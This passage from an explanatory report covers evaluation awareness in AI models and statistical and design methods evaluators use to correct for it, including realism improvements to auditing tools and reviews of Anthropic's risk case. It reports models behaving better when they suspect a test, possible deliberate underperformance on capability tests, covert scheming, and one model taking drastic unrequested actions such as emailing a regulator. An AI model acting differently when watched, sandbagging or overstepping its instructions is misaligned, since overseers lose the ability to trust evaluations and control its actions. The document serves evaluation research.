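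Recognising a test can also make an AI model behave worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 AI models with public weights and found that describing a harmful request as hypothetical made one of them, Qwen2-7B, comply 30 percentage points more often. If a model treats a test scenario as fiction in the same way, the test may overstate how much harm the model would do in real use.

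Recognising tests and acting on that recognition are also separate abilities, or at least separate measurements. Nayan and colleagues compared the results of several kinds of experiment and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant. With about 35 AI models, however, a significance test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time, so this is only limited evidence of independence. The one significant correlation was strong, at −0.79, and linked detection to behaviour. AI models that were better at telling tests from real use were less resistant to changes in how a request was framed.

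Some of what looks like test awareness is sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues had AI models sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676. Its score fell to 0.508 with prompts in which benchmark-style formatting no longer indicated a test. Most of the models were small, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

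### Comparing two versions of a task

An evaluator can estimate how test-like features affect a system's behaviour by writing each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and randomly assigning runs to them. Randomisation removes other systematic differences between the groups, so any gap in misbehaviour larger than chance would explain comes from the difference between the versions.

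If the ordinary version lowers the share of suspicious runs from 95% to 75%, the misbehaviour rate in the earlier example rises from 0.35% to 1.33%. Dividing this increase of 0.98 points by the 0.20 reduction in suspicion gives 4.9 points, which equals θ_u − θ_s. The evaluator would need about 1,350 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the ordinary version lowered suspicion only to 90%, the evaluator would need about 12,000 runs of each.

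The division is valid only if the two versions differ in nothing else that affects behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that the grader must apply the same standard to both, since otherwise a change in grading could look like a change in behaviour. They also point out that some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests and so have no natural ordinary version.

Choosing the ordinary version is difficult. In one experiment, Nayan and colleagues sent 35 AI models the same harmful requests with different framings.

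| Framing of the request | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
| Statement that the situation is real | 12.2% |
| Statement that a grader will assess the reply | 13.2% |

The last two are both 5 or 6 percentage points below the original but only one point apart, so an evaluator who compared only those two might conclude that framing hardly matters. Telling an AI model that a situation is real is unusual, and evidently is itself a cue.

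Nayan and colleagues also ran harmless prompts in duplicate and found almost no difference between the copies, so noise in the procedure can't explain the gap. The results depended heavily on the grader. An AI judge found significant framing effects in 21 of 140 comparisons, while a simple search for key phrases found one.

A difference of zero is the hardest result to interpret, because it could mean that the AI model behaves consistently or that it recognised both versions as tests equally often. The formula multiplies the difference in behaviour by the difference in suspicion, so the result is zero if either difference is zero. An AI model that behaved well whenever a test seemed at all possible would pass the comparison every time, unless one version completely removed its suspicion in at least some runs.

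### Bounds from an assumed difference

When an evaluator can't measure the effect of suspicion, the alternative is to assume a range of possible effects and calculate what each implies. Let k be the number of times more common misbehaviour is when the AI model does not suspect a test. The measured rate then has to be multiplied by

[b + (1 − b)k] / [a + (1 − a)k].

The next table applies this to a measured rate of 0.345%, with suspicion in 5% of real runs.

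| Assumed k | Rate in use if the AI model suspects 95% of test runs | Rate in use if it suspects 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| No limit | 6.6% | 32.8% |

The last row assumes that the AI model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so every observed failure comes from the few unsuspicious runs. This is the worst case, and it requires no guess about k, but it does require a reliable value for a, which is difficult to obtain when the model can suspect a test without saying so.

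By the rule of three, no failures in 3,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of misbehaviour in the test. In the worst case, runs in which the AI model suspected a test provide no evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect one. If it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only the other 120 provide that evidence, and the upper bound on misbehaviour when it is unsuspicious is about 2.5%. If it suspected a test in every run, the results give no upper bound for that behaviour.

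Some conclusions do not depend on any of these numbers. A failure shows that the AI model can fail in that way under those conditions, so the nine runs with Mythos 5 are informative whether or not it recognised the exercise. If the evaluator has good evidence that tests suppress a behaviour, the measured rate is a lower bound on the rate in use, apart from sampling error. A claim that the rate is below some limit is the least secure. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a 5% rate of scheming in a test, where scheming means covertly pursuing other goals, and a limit of 10%. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the AI model passes even though its rate in use is 25%.

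### Unusual patterns of answers

Psychologists have a different tool, person-fit statistics, for people who do not answer an exam in the normal way. These measure how improbable a person's pattern of answers is under the item response model that fits everyone else. Someone who copies from a neighbour, for example, may get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, which is improbable even if the total score looks ordinary.

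One widely used statistic starts with the log-likelihood of the whole pattern. Let x_i be 1 if the AI model misbehaves in scenario i and 0 if it does not, and let p_i be the probability of misbehaviour that the measurement model predicts. Then

ℓ = Σ [x_i ln p_i + (1 − x_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

The analyst subtracts the expected value of ℓ under the measurement model from the observed ℓ, then divides by the standard deviation of ℓ. A large negative result means the pattern is very surprising.

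Suppose six scenarios offer increasing temptation. The first three look like routine work, and the last three are dramatic and easy to recognise as tests.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of misbehaviour | 5% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| First AI model misbehaves | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Second AI model misbehaves | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

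Both AI models have a misbehaviour rate of 50%. The first pattern has a probability of 36%, and the second about 2 in a million. The expected value of ℓ is −2.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the second model's ℓ is −13.0, more than seven standard deviations lower. Recognition of the dramatic scenarios would explain this, but so would a broken grader or unusual weaknesses in the model. The person-fit statistic therefore gives the evaluator only a reason to read those transcripts.

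The method needs predicted probabilities from a comparison group that does not adapt to tests. If every AI model in the group behaves well in scenarios recognisable as tests, the item response model will estimate that those scenarios offer little temptation, and the pattern will look normal. The evaluation must also include scenarios that vary in how recognisable they are. Estimating an AI model's general tendency to misbehave from the same answers being checked uses the data twice, which usually makes the check less sensitive.

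Person-fit statistics look for odd patterns in a set of responses, so they cannot distinguish an AI model that recognises every scenario and behaves well in all of them from one that behaves well everywhere. Both produce the same row of zeros. Such consistency defeats person-fit statistics even more easily than it defeats randomised comparisons.

### Making tests harder to recognise

More realistic tests reduce a, the share of test runs that arouse suspicion. Souly and colleagues tried this by adapting Petri, the automated auditing tool. They noticed that its auditor often invented implausibly convenient tools or gave fake-looking responses. So they studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally sends and built a test environment with similar instructions and tools.

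They then separated two sources of suspicion, the environment and the task. For the environment, they repeated ordinary jobs from AISI's own use of Claude Code in the test environment and asked AI models to tell the copies from the originals. Most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the environment alone gave them little evidence of a test. Scenarios with opportunities for sabotage still looked more like tests than real work did, even in the improved environment. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved version less test-like than standard Petri 74% of the time.

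When evaluators study dangerous work that AI models rarely do, suspicion caused by the task itself may be unavoidable. This need not bias the result, because the error depends on a − b, not on a alone. The same task would presumably also arouse suspicion if a company really gave it to a model.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four AI models. An AI judge flagged some transcripts, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that their test could have missed an AI model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught. Petri introduces a further selection effect, because its auditor can roll back the conversation and try again when the AI model voices suspicion. The final branch may still contain suspicion that the auditor didn't notice.

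*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two further improvements. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool response. A copy of the AI model under test criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and another copy of the model picks the most realistic one. In the second improvement, the model under test runs inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those of ordinary use.

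To measure realism, the researchers showed each AI model an audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

| AI model tested | All audits: standard, then with refinement | Coding audits: standard, then in a real tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10%, then 26% | 9%, then 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2%, then 7% | 2%, then 3% |
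| GPT-5.5 | 1%, then 6% | 0.1%, then 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14%, then 23% | 1%, then 3% |

Every figure improved, and in coding audits the two methods worked better together than either did alone. All the figures are still far below 50%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could nearly always pick out the audit. An AI model that can do so when asked may not suspect a test unprompted, so these results probably overstate how aware the models would be during an audit. They may also overstate the benefit of refinement, because copies of the same AI model chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts. Separate judges did find that the AI models voiced suspicion less often, although GPT-5.5 had already done so rarely.

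As the audits became more realistic, average scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Refinement made the audits longer and subtler for every AI model, and Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference in scores to how each model responded. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt requests for harm but more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing, and the subtler audits seldom created the conditions for them.

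Refinement therefore changes the AI model's situation as well as whether it suspects a test, so the change in misbehaviour can't be used to estimate θ_u − θ_s. The auditor also strayed from its original instructions, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took account of the audit's purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Realism still improved in audits that stayed on topic.

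Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between realism and breadth. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about as much on longer audits with many branches as on refined audits, the worst branch contained more worrying behaviour but was much less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and refinement when there is reason to think an AI model adapts to tests. OpenAI's deployment simulation is closer to ordinary use, but it can't supply high-stakes situations that users have not yet created.

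### When the case for safety rests on limited ability

If tests of conduct are hard to interpret, a developer can argue instead that an AI model could not cause a catastrophe even if it were misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case about misalignment by claiming that the company's AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes claims about their alignment and the safeguards around them. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

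Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the AI models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

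The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had itself become less certain. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk as low instead of very low, citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

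An argument from limited ability avoids part of the two-rate problem, because an AI model that can't carry out a harmful plan won't do so in use, however it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But the evidence of limited ability still comes largely from tests, and an AI model that recognised them could perform below its best. Anthropic's report therefore lists another limitation, that the AI model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. The argument also has to be made again for each more capable AI model. If a later one could carry out a harmful plan, the conclusion that METR based mainly on limited capability would have to rest on evidence about alignment and safeguards.
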